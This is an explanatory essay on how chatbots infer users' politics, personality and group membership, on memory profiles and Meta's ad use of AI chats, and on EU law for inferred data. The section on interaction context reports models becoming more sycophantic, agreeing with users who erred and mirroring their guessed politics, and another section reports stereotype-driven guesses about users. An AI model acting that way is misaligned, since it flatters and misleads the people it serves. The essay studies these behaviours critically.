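If a user has openly stated a view on one subject, a system may be able to infer their views on others without looking for hints in posts about sports or music. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements, on a five-point scale. Views on quite different subjects were often correlated. For example, agreement that the government should prioritize climate change correlated at .58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society.

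They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict the person's answer to another, for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The correlations in its predictions closely resembled the real ones, with a correlation of .77. It was still .72 for pairs of statements with dissimilar wording, so the model was not just matching statements that sounded alike.

However, GPT-4o's predictions made people look far more consistent than they are. Correlations between people's real answers ranged from −.65 to .76, while many of the correlations between predicted answers were close to −1 or 1. Some of this exaggeration comes from asking for a single best guess. For example, if two attitudes correlate at .58, and answers to both average 3 and are equally spread out, then the best guesses for people who answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the first statement are 2, 2, 3,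 4 and 4 for the second, after rounding. Those guesses correlate at .95 with the first answers, even though they are based on the true correlation of .58.

A profile that stores only best guesses has the same defect. If views on climate change and guns follow a bell curve and have a correlation of .58, about 30% of people would fall on opposite sides of the median on the two issues. A user who wants action on climate change and also likes guns is therefore not unusual, but a system that infers her views on guns from her views on climate would be wrong about her.

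Ma and Powell also tested predictions for individuals. The table shows how often GPT-4o and a statistical model trained on the survey data each chose a participant's exact answer from the five options. Chance accuracy was 29.4%.

| Answers used for the prediction | GPT-4o | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on similar statements | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 on similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 on dissimilar statements | 40.4% | 44.4% |
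| 8 on dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% |

An exact match is a strict test, since "agree" counts as wrong if the person strongly agrees. But the researchers made prediction easier by picking the dissimilar statements that correlated most strongly with the target in their own data, while a chatbot has only what the user happens to mention. Even the trained model was wrong about half the time, which suggests that a better language model could improve only so much with the same few answers, though a larger survey might raise that limit.

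*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It covers six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Scripted users gave their opinion on a subject such as abortion during small talk, and at the end of the conversation the system guessed their general ideology on a 0–10 scale. Timoneda reports that the systems placed the users correctly and that some also adjusted their answers to the user's views.

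But a scripted user has no opinions beyond the script, so a "correct" guess about her ideology shows only that the system followed the usual pattern, in which people who oppose abortion are conservative. The experiment included no one who opposes abortion and votes for the left, as some real people do. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the test on forum posts with models released this year. Newer models may well find more clues in the same posts, but they are still limited by what the posts contain.

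### Personality from Facebook posts

Earlier research tried to infer personality, which is broader than an attitude because it concerns how someone generally thinks and behaves. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, from each person's 200 most recent status updates.

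The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .29 on average, ranging from .22 to .33 for individual traits. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of .29 puts someone on the correct side of the median about 59% of the time. GPT-4 averaged .31 and GPT-3.5 averaged .27, and the difference was not significant for any single trait. In earlier work, programs trained for this purpose had averaged .37. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a later study with GPT-4 that found correlations of about .25 to .40, so the results had not changed much.

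People who know the user may not be much more accurate than the models. For 68 of the users, the researchers also had ratings from Facebook friends, which correlated with the users' own scores at .30. Peters and Matz conclude that the models were about as accurate as human observers. The estimate is rough because the sample was so small, and the friends' questionnaire had only 10 items, which would have made their ratings less precise.

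### Right and wrong for the same reason

Much of the accuracy of these inferences depends on generalizations about groups. Suppose that 70% of the people who praise Taylor Swift on a forum are Democrats. A program that labels all of them Democrats will be right 70% of the time and wrong about every Republican fan. It mislabels only the people whose politics are unusual for the group, and reading more of their posts about her concerts won't correct those mistakes.

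The personality ratings contain a possible example. Both GPT models rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although the questionnaires showed no significant difference in that direction. The models also missed a difference in neuroticism that the questionnaires found. Peters and Matz suggest that the cause could be biased training data or differences in how men and women express themselves online. The models ranked people about as well among women as among men.

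In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested stereotypes more directly, using 14,000 simulated conversations and three small models, including the Llama model from the forum study. The simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, and some of these were stereotypical of a group. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity which group the model has assigned the user to.

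For Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, such as miso soup, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. For Llama, the probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which users stated their gender and then brought up interests typical of another gender.

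The experiment used simulated users, so it can't show how often such guesses would be right about real people. It also concerns group membership, not attitudes. But a model that guesses someone's group from her hobbies could then guess her politics from that group, and an error in the first guess would carry over into the second.

Users would have trouble discovering such an error. When simulated users who had not mentioned any group asked directly about their race or gender, for example, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, one of these users asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

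## Chatbots with a long history: answers fitted to inferred views

Many chatbots now keep information from earlier conversations, so what a model infers about a user one week can affect its answers the next. The user can't tell how an answer would have read without her history. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without that history for 38 American college students.

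### Two weeks of ordinary use

For two weeks, the students asked their usual chatbot questions on a website running GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. Each student had one continuous conversation. The conversations averaged 90 queries, with a range of 14 to 277, and covered subjects such as statistics, personal finance, food and anime. Few queries were about politics. Seventeen students had described themselves as liberal or very liberal, 10 as moderate and 11 as conservative or very conservative.

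The researchers then looked for two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, such as telling someone who behaved badly that she did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, such as explaining immigration policy to a conservative from a conservative angle. Unlike flattery, reliably mirroring a user's politics requires some idea of what they are.

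### Agreement rose most with memory profiles

To measure agreement, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had ruled against the poster in every case. ChatGPT rewrote the posts as short questions that any student might ask. In one, a traveler with a visa spends a 17-hour delay in a free hotel while a friend without a visa stays at the airport.

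Five models answered these questions, and a sixth, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer suggested the asker had done anything wrong. Answers that did not suggest this counted as sycophantic. GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

The models answered under four conditions: with no background, with unrelated conversations of the same length as the student's, with the student's own conversations, and with a memory profile. To build the profile, a model read the student's conversations in chunks and summarized what they suggested about the student's personality in at most 20 sentences.

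The first column below gives the share of sycophantic answers without background, and the others give the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | No background | Unrelated chats | Own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |
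| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |

The last two columns show estimates for students who were neither men nor liberal. The estimates for other students differ from these by at most about eight points.

Memory profiles greatly increased agreement for Claude and Gemini, but made no significant difference for Llama or GPT-5.1. An alternative analysis that combined all kinds of background found a significant 6-point increase for GPT-5.1. The Llama figures for chats are less reliable than the rest because long conversations often made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers discarded those cases. Developers have since replaced all five models.

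The rates without background may overstate the problem. Reddit users judged the original posts, but the rewriting removed details and turned romantic partners into friends. One rewritten question is whether it is wrong to want some quiet time after work, and a sensible person could answer no. The changes across each row are more informative, because the questions stayed the same.

These changes are weak evidence that the models were responding to anything they had inferred about the student. For three of the models, unrelated chats also increased agreement. In the two models the researchers checked, how accurately the model guessed a student's personality made no significant difference. The memory profile also came with an instruction to answer according to the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information in the profile. They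 could have tested this by giving the models another student's profile with the same instruction.

### Political answers followed accurate guesses

To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as abortion, taxes and election integrity. For each topic, students saw two answers from the same model, one written with their chat history and one without. Without knowing which was which, they rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer reflected their own politics.

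Each model also wrote a paragraph guessing the student's political views. Students found Claude's paragraph at least somewhat accurate in 17 cases (45%) and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 27 (71%). The remaining cases include those where the model declined to guess.

Access to the history did not by itself bring the answers significantly closer to students' views. The answers did move closer when students said the model had guessed their views accurately. Students who called the guess "very accurate" rated the answers written with their history as more similar to their views than did students for whom the model made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. These differences are modest, since "somewhat similar" and "very similar" are one point apart on the scale.

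Some students might rate everything highly, both the guess about their politics and any answer they read. The main analysis doesn't fully rule this out, because it doesn't test whether students who liked the guess also gave higher ratings to the answers written without their history. But a comparison of each student's paired ratings showed the same pattern, which makes this explanation less likely.

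Students gave the two answers different ratings 48% of the time. That figure is weak evidence about personalization, because a model asked twice for "one policy" may choose a different policy the second time. In one pair, the first answer proposed voter identification and the second proposed paper ballots. Comparing pairs of answers both written without the history would have shown how often ratings differ by chance.

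It is also unclear whether the mirroring was excessive, as the definition of perspective sycophancy requires. The ratings measure how closely an answer matches the student's politics, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that judging how much similarity is too much depends on values.

### ChatGPT and two invented voters

Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, because developers don't give researchers' software access to them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's memory by hand, using new accounts and GPT-4o. They invented a Republican and a Democratic voter and gave each an opinion on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programs. Neither persona named a party.

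The researchers typed the four statements into ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to every conversation, or discussed the subjects with ChatGPT until its memory feature saved the opinions. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions.

Some answers differed a lot between personas. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programs, less regulation and secure borders to the Republican persona with custom instructions. It suggested education for girls and marginalized communities, action on climate change, and human rights to the Democratic one. Neither persona had mentioned immigration or the climate, so ChatGPT was apparently inferring views that usually accompany the four it had been given. Answers about the effects of climate change and about scientific news hardly varied.

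The researchers also measured word overlap, dividing the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number that appear in either. The two Republican versions had an average overlap of 0.23, no higher than the overlap between Republican and Democratic versions. That was 0.24, whether the opinions came from memory or custom instructions. The evidence for tailoring therefore rests on the researchers' reading of the answers, and people who know which persona an answer was for may find the pattern they expect. The researchers asked most questions only once per version, even though ChatGPT's choice of news stories varied widely when the same account asked again.

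The task is also easier with personas than with real users. The personas have four clear, consistent opinions on subjects that divide the American parties, whereas the students in the two-week study mostly asked about other things. Like Timoneda's scripted users, the personas have no other opinions that ChatGPT could get wrong.

### How scattered remarks become a profile

The persona study also offers some evidence of what ChatGPT saved to memory at the time. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers repeated the four statements up to ten times. After eight messages about abortion, it saved a paragraph that began with the Democratic persona's strong support for abortion rights, and it then saved her views on diversity programs and guns at the first mention. It saved the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programs and concern about vaccination only when the researchers told it to,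 after 20 messages about the first and 10 about the second. The study used only one account for each persona, so this difference could be chance. If it is a regular pattern, profiles will be more complete for people with some views than for others.

OpenAI has since changed how the memory works. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now reads across many conversations and writes and updates a summary, without the user having to ask it to remember something. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected applications such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT looks for details relevant to the user's question and uses them in its answer.

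Suppose the news reader also uses a chatbot like this. In March, she asks it to polish her mother's letter complaining about side B's housing plan. In May, she asks for the weakest points in side B's platform, because her brother supports it and they like to argue. In June, she grumbles that a side B columnist writes long sentences. A summary of these conversations might describe her as "skeptical of side B" and leave out the reasons to doubt that description: the letter was her mother's, she wanted points for arguing with her brother, and her complaint about the columnist was about style. If she asks about a tax bill in September, the summary could lead the chatbot to begin its answer with side B's mistakes.

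OpenAI describes tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, but no test of whether it guesses unstated attitudes correctly. OpenAI does want memory to follow "implicit preferences", but its example is a user who should get local suggestions because she has said she lives near San Francisco. Inferring that preference is very different from inferring an attitude she might not recognize.

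Google's Gemini can draw on a user's emails and photos, which often exceed what the model can read at once. Google selects and condenses the relevant pieces with a technique it calls "context packing." In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. According to 9to5Google (2026), Gemini avoids making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them if the user asks.

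Anthropic's default is stricter. According to its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves information by topic during a chat, but does not store politics, religion, health and similar subjects unless the user turns this on. Users who do so see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Users can also read, edit or delete every saved file, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The default should keep a line like "skeptical of side B" out of the profile. But a model could still guess the user's politics from the topics that remain, since even forum posts on other subjects can reveal a writer's party.

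Finding and removing a wrong inference can take some work. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave things out, and that the list of sources beneath an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but does not delete the source. With both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind a memory the system made from it. The user would need to find the line in the summary, work out which chats it came from, and remove both the line and the chats.

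### Why people accept vague descriptions

Jain and colleagues checked the accuracy of profiles by asking users, but people readily accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each what looked like an individual result. They had all received the same text, drawn largely from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

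In one example from Jain and colleagues' survey, the user's conversations had mostly been about statistics, programming and lab results. One paragraph described the user's politics as "pragmatic" and evidence-based, probably moderate or independent. The other gave no guess, because the user had said nothing about politics. The second response is better supported, but the survey could count only the first as accurate. GPT-4.1 Mini's higher score may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to guess.

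The makeup of the sample would also have favored a vague guess. A paragraph describing every student as a moderate would have been right for 10 of the 38 and only one step away for another 13. If all 23 of those students had rated it "somewhat accurate", it would have scored 61% without using anyone's history.

Two changes would make it much harder for a vague paragraph to pass the check. The researchers could show each student five paragraphs, one about her and four about other students, and ask her to pick her own. About 8 of 38 students would pick correctly by guessing. The researchers could also ask people who had not seen the chats to place each paragraph on the scale from very liberal to very conservative, then compare that placement with the position the student chose before the study.

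Students did reject some guesses, so their ratings contain some information. In the perspective sycophancy result, answers also moved closer to students' views when the students rated the guess as accurate, which would be surprising if the ratings measured only politeness.

### When the user says the profile is wrong

Google advises the father at the golf course to tell Gemini "I don't like golf". His statement should be reliable, because he knows whether he likes golf and has little reason to hide it. The reader's denial would be less reliable if the chatbot told her that she was prejudiced against supporters of side B, because she might deny it whether or not it was true.

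Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how much a denial should count in each case. Suppose the system starts out 50% confident in both claims. The other figures here are invented:

| | Loves golf | Prejudiced against side B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a denial if the claim is true | 2% | 80% |
| Chance of a denial if the claim is false | 95% | 95% |
| Probability of the claim after a denial | 2% | 46% |

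The denial nearly rules out the claim about golf but only slightly lowers the probability of the claim about prejudice. It would raise that probability only if people with the prejudice denied it more often than people without it, which is unlikely because nearly everyone without it will deny it.

A system that treats both answers as confirmation is therefore making a logical mistake. With the figures above, an admission would raise the probability of prejudice from 50% to 80%. The probabilities after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the starting 50%, so if one answer raises the probability, the other must lower it.

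A developer might decide that denials are weak evidence and ignore them. The reader then couldn't correct the profile by talking to the chatbot. Her behavior might not correct it either, because the system could treat reading side B's articles to the end as a sign that she is controlling her prejudice, and closing them as a sign that she is showing it. The label would then fit anything she did, so it couldn't predict her behavior.

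To avoid this, the developer should decide in advance what result would remove the label, and run a test that could produce that result. For example, the developer should remove the label if the reader rates several arguments the same whether they carry side A's byline or side B's. Without such a test, a disputed claim of prejudice is little more than a guess, and the developer has no good reason to keep the label.

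It would also help to ask what the reader is denying. She may mean that she doesn't criticize side B more than side A, which the developer can check in the record. She may agree that she does but explain that her mother wrote the letter, which corrects the interpretation, much as the son explains the golf photos. Or she may admit the prejudice, so that the inference is correct, but object to the chatbot using it to guide its answers.

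### How a profile can create its own evidence

In one of OpenAI's examples of good memory, a user asks for help planning a trip to Singapore. ChatGPT recalls that he dislikes cramped seating, so it plays down the city's hawker centers, which are halls of food stalls with shared tables. This is probably helpful, but if he never eats at one, he won't find out whether he likes them, and his later chats will contain nothing to contradict ChatGPT's profile of him.

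Political answers could have the same effect. If the chatbot tells the reader mostly about side B's mistakes, she will tend to ask about those mistakes, and her questions will go into the history the system uses to update its summary. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search, which can affect what it finds.

Whether the error grows depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose the reader has no leaning, so half of her questions would be critical of side B if she got balanced answers. The wrong profile makes 70% of the material in the chatbot's answers critical. Her questions follow that material 60% of the way, so 62% of them are critical. The chatbot then adjusts its next answers, either matching the share in her questions or doubling its distance from 50%:

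| Round | Critical material, matching | Critical questions | Critical material, doubling | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 57% | 74% | 64% |
| 3 | 57% | 54% | 79% | 67% |

The error fades if the chatbot only matches the views in her questions, but grows if it exaggerates them. As the error grows, the developer who checks the log finds more support for the profile each time. Exaggeration is a realistic worry because, when Ma and Powell asked GPT-4o to predict survey answers, its predictions made people's attitudes look far more consistent than they were.

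No study described here has followed this whole loop with a chatbot. Jain and colleagues measured changes in the models' answers but not in what students asked or believed afterwards. They cite an experiment by Nikhil Sharma and colleagues in which people searched more selectively for political information when they used a language model. In the movie experiment by Agan and colleagues, people shown a biased ranking made more biased choices. Each study covers part of the loop, so the loop is plausible for chatbots, but nobody knows how strong it is.

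Tailored answers might also change the reader's mind. After a year of hearing mostly about side B's failures, she might become skeptical of side B. The profile was wrong when the system wrote it, but it would then be accurate, and she would confirm it if asked.

A developer can keep these effects out of the evidence by answering a random tenth of the reader's questions without the profile, and updating the profile only from her follow-up questions to those answers. In the example, about half of those follow-ups would be critical of side B, which would reveal the mistake. The developer would have to keep these answers separate from the tailored ones, because in one continuous conversation her next question may still reflect earlier tailored answers.

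## Meta's use of AI chats for advertising, and the law on inferred data

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its assistant, Meta AI, to select the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta says it does not show ads based on chats about politics, religion and several other subjects. It could still infer users' attitudes without breaking that promise, and users' power to refuse, see or correct those inferences depends on where they live.

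### What Meta announced

In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, published in October 2025, Meta (2025) said that on December 16 it would start using people's voice and text chats with its AI features to personalize content and ads. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would not use earlier conversations. Chats on WhatsApp affect what a user sees on Meta's other apps only if she has linked her accounts.

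Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* explains that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user. For example, the news reader's brother might mention in a chat that she can't stand side B. Wang (2025) reports in *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* that the change applies only to people who use Meta AI, so his remark should matter only if she uses it too.

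Meta lists seven subjects that it does not use to show ads: religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. Meta makes no similar promise about posts and reels in the announcement.

The promise also concerns the topics people discuss, not what a program can infer from them. GPT-4o identified the party of many Reddit users from posts that weren't about politics, so a chat about electric trucks or concert tickets may contain some political information. An advertising system could use that information without storing the word "Democrat", by learning which ads people with similar chats click on. Meta's announcement doesn't rule this out. The list also doesn't include prejudice, and a system might classify a complaint about women drivers as a chat about traffic.

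To leave out political chats, Meta has to recognize them. Suppose its software catches 95% of them and its errors are independent. If a user has 40 political chats in a year, there is an 87% chance that the software misses at least one.

Meta's announcement describes users as "in control" and able to adjust their ad preferences, but a Meta spokesperson told Ars Technica that "there is no opt out for this feature", according to GCN's *Meta links AI-powered chat features to ad targeting with no opt-out*. Users who object can only stop using Meta AI. Meta excluded the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea from the feature, at least initially, according to *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025).

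### What changed in 2026

In June, Meta announced that it would also use data from other businesses, such as purchases on their websites, to choose posts and shape the assistant's answers. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) describes a setting that lets people refuse this. Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* notes that Meta still collects the data when people refuse, but stops using it for personalization. The update adds no such setting for chats with Meta AI, so a user can stop Meta from shaping her feed based on a tent she bought elsewhere, but she can't stop it from using a chat about camping.

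More than 36 consumer groups have complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that people can't make an informed choice about Meta's use of their AI chats for advertising, according to The News International's *Meta AI ads policy raises privacy concerns across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* (2026).

The most recent account of Meta's practice comes from a Japanese government review. 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026), a news report from November, says Meta told the reviewers that it uses Meta AI's chats with people aged 18 and over for advertising. Meta, Google and the Japanese company LY Corporation all use AI to infer users' interests and characteristics, while TikTok said it does not. Opting out of ad use does not delete the data at any of the four companies. Meta deletes it on request, which can take up to 90 days.

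### How ChatGPT differs

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid tiers. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see conversations. The sources for its other rules are its help page for advertisers, a report by Search Engine Land and, for Europe, Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*.

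| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | On Facebook and Instagram, not in the assistant | In ChatGPT |
| What can influence them | Chats since December 16, 2025, and other activity | The current chat and, with personalization on, wider ChatGPT use |
| Sensitive subjects | Meta does not use them to show ads | OpenAI shows no ads in those chats |
| Refusal | No opt-out for chats | Users can turn personalization off but still see ads |
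| European Union | Initially excluded | Personalized ads only with consent |

OpenAI's rule about sensitive subjects determines where ads appear, but it doesn't settle whether a political conversation on Monday could influence an ad shown beside a question about holidays on Tuesday. Keeping chats from advertisers doesn't settle that either, because OpenAI selects the ads itself.

In the European Union, users who refuse personalized ads get ads based on the current conversation and a rough location, without chat history or memory. A stored line such as "skeptical of side B" would therefore not affect which ads the reader sees. Google told the Japanese reviewers that it does not use conversations with Gemini for targeted ads.

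### What users know about such inferences

Meta has notified users outside the excluded regions of the change, but being notified does not mean they agreed to it. A notice also helps only if people understand what it allows. Meta's hiking example involves an interest the user openly mentioned, so it gives her little reason to expect Meta to guess her politics from a chat about trucks.

People are poor at judging what a program can infer from text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short pieces of writing and asked what personal characteristics a language model could infer from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the text to prevent an inference, they succeeded in 28% of cases. The study didn't test inferences about prejudice, which users would probably find even harder to anticipate.

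Many people have also been unaware of the profiles companies already hold on them. Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, surveyed 963 American Facebook users for the Pew Research Center and directed them to the page listing the interests and traits Facebook had assigned them. Before that, 74% had not known the list existed. Facebook had assigned a political leaning to about half of the users, and 27% of those people said it described them not very or not at all accurately.

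That survey took place in 2018, before today's chatbots existed, and publicity about data collection since then may have made users more aware. Neither study asked Meta AI's users about ads. Still, the results make it hard to treat continued use of a chatbot as evidence that the user expected it to infer her attitudes.

### When an inference is personal data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice applied this definition to opinions in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), in which a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam. The Court held that the examiner's comments were the trainee's personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect.

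A label such as "averse to side B" in the reader's profile is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong. A general rule such as "people who ask about electric trucks tend to favor side A" becomes personal data only when a system applies it to her. If a company replaces her name with a code but can still identify her, the label remains personal data for that company. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) cites a ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one organization but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

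The Court took a narrower view in *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014). Applicants for Dutch residence permits had a right to the personal data in their files, but not to the official's legal analysis, which the Court did not count as personal data. A company could similarly accept that the label is the reader's personal data but argue that the reasoning behind it is not.

### Sensitive inferences

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data unless an exception applies, including data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and racial or ethnic origin, and data about health and sexual orientation. Most of Meta's seven subjects closely match categories on this list.

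The Court has ruled that data can fall under Article 9 because of what they reveal indirectly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organization to declare his interests, including details about his spouse or partner, for publication online. The Court held that the data were sensitive because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from a partner's name.

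In Case C-252/21 (2023), Meta was linking people's visits to other websites and apps to their Facebook accounts. Some of those visits, such as those to the site of a political party or a dating service for gay people, could reveal sensitive facts. The Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

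In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court held that orders from an online pharmacy were health data even though it was only probable that the medicines were for the customers. A company that stores the label "averse to side B" therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that the label is only a guess.

The Court did not specify in these rulings how likely an inference must be before the underlying data become sensitive, so it is less clear how the rulings apply to unlabeled chats. If Article 9 covers any text from which a program could guess someone's politics, it covers most chat logs. The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that inference makes special categories of sensitive data unworkable, and that the law should focus on how companies use data and the harm they cause.

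Article 9 doesn't list prejudice. A person's considered belief that one ethnic group is inferior might count as a political opinion or a philosophical belief, but an automatic association that she rejects is hard to describe as either. The label "averse to side B" may therefore get stronger protection than "biased against women", although many people would find the second more damaging.

### Explicit consent

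Explicit consent is the only realistic exception for most companies that want to use Article 9 data to choose ads. The company must first tell the user what it will do, and she must then agree to that specific purpose in a clear statement. She must also be free to refuse. Accepting general terms of service is not enough.

In the 2023 Meta case, the Court added that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need, without giving up the service. Meta could offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

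A question such as "May we infer your political views from your chats to choose ads?" could satisfy these rules, since a user knows her views and can judge what she might reveal. If the company asked to infer prejudices she might not recognize, she would understand the kind of inference but have little idea what it would find. Her consent could still be legally valid, because the GDPR requires companies to explain the processing and its purpose, not to predict the result.

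Explicit consent would not make this kind of political targeting lawful on Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses Article 9 data, with no exception for consent.

Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has given Facebook and Instagram users a choice about ordinary ads. Since January 2026, Meta has offered them free versions with "less personalized" ads, chosen based on what they view in the current session and basic details such as age, location and gender. Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that Meta estimates this option uses 90% less data than full personalization, but that the company has not disclosed how many people chose it.

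### Seeing, correcting and stopping an inference

The GDPR gives people several rights over an inference once a company has made it. They work quite differently for a political view that the user knows she has and for a prejudice that she doesn't recognize:

| Right | Political leaning she knows about | Prejudice she does not recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She can see the label and judge it | She can see the label but may be unable to judge it |
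| Correction | Her own statement is strong evidence | Her denial is weak evidence |
| Objection to direct marketing | She need not show that the label is wrong | She need not show that the label is wrong |

Under Article 15, the reader can ask for a copy of her data, including inferred data. For automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company refused a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that meaningful information means an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information. Few ads would affect the reader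 significantly enough to give her the same right to an explanation.

Article 16 gives the reader the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but she may have to provide evidence. In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), which concerned a refugee's recorded gender, the Court held that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that the data are inaccurate, as long as its demands are reasonable. The reader could easily provide evidence of which party she supports, but if a system labeled her prejudiced, she would have to show that she lacks an attitude she might not notice even if she had it.

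Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argue in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* that the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to opinions. Under their reading, a user could challenge an inferred label as well as the facts behind it. Some lawyers think instead that opinions can't be inaccurate in the legal sense, because they are matters of judgment.

In practice, she would do better to challenge the evidence. If the label rests partly on her mother's letter about side B's housing plan, she can prove that she didn't write it. She could also demand more accurate wording, replacing "averse to side B", which is a claim about her mind, with what the system observed, such as "closed 14 of 15 side B articles within ten seconds". If the data are incomplete, Article 16 allows her to add a statement, for example that she had read the same stories elsewhere.

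If she only wants the label to stop affecting her ads, the right remedy is to object to the profiling rather than ask for a correction. Article 21 gives people an unconditional right to object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. She doesn't have to prove that the profile is wrong, either to object or to withdraw any consent she has given.

She may also be able to have the label erased even if it is accurate. A case now before the Court concerns a man who left the Catholic Church and wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. The Diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that Advocate General Laila Medina, whose opinion does not bind the Court, thinks he can seek erasure unless the Church shows compelling reasons to keep the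 record. The baptism took place, so his claim does not depend on the entry being false.

However, deleting a label doesn't delete the log it was inferred from. If the company keeps the log and has lawful grounds to use it, the system could make the same inference again. To prevent that, she would also need to object to the profiling.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

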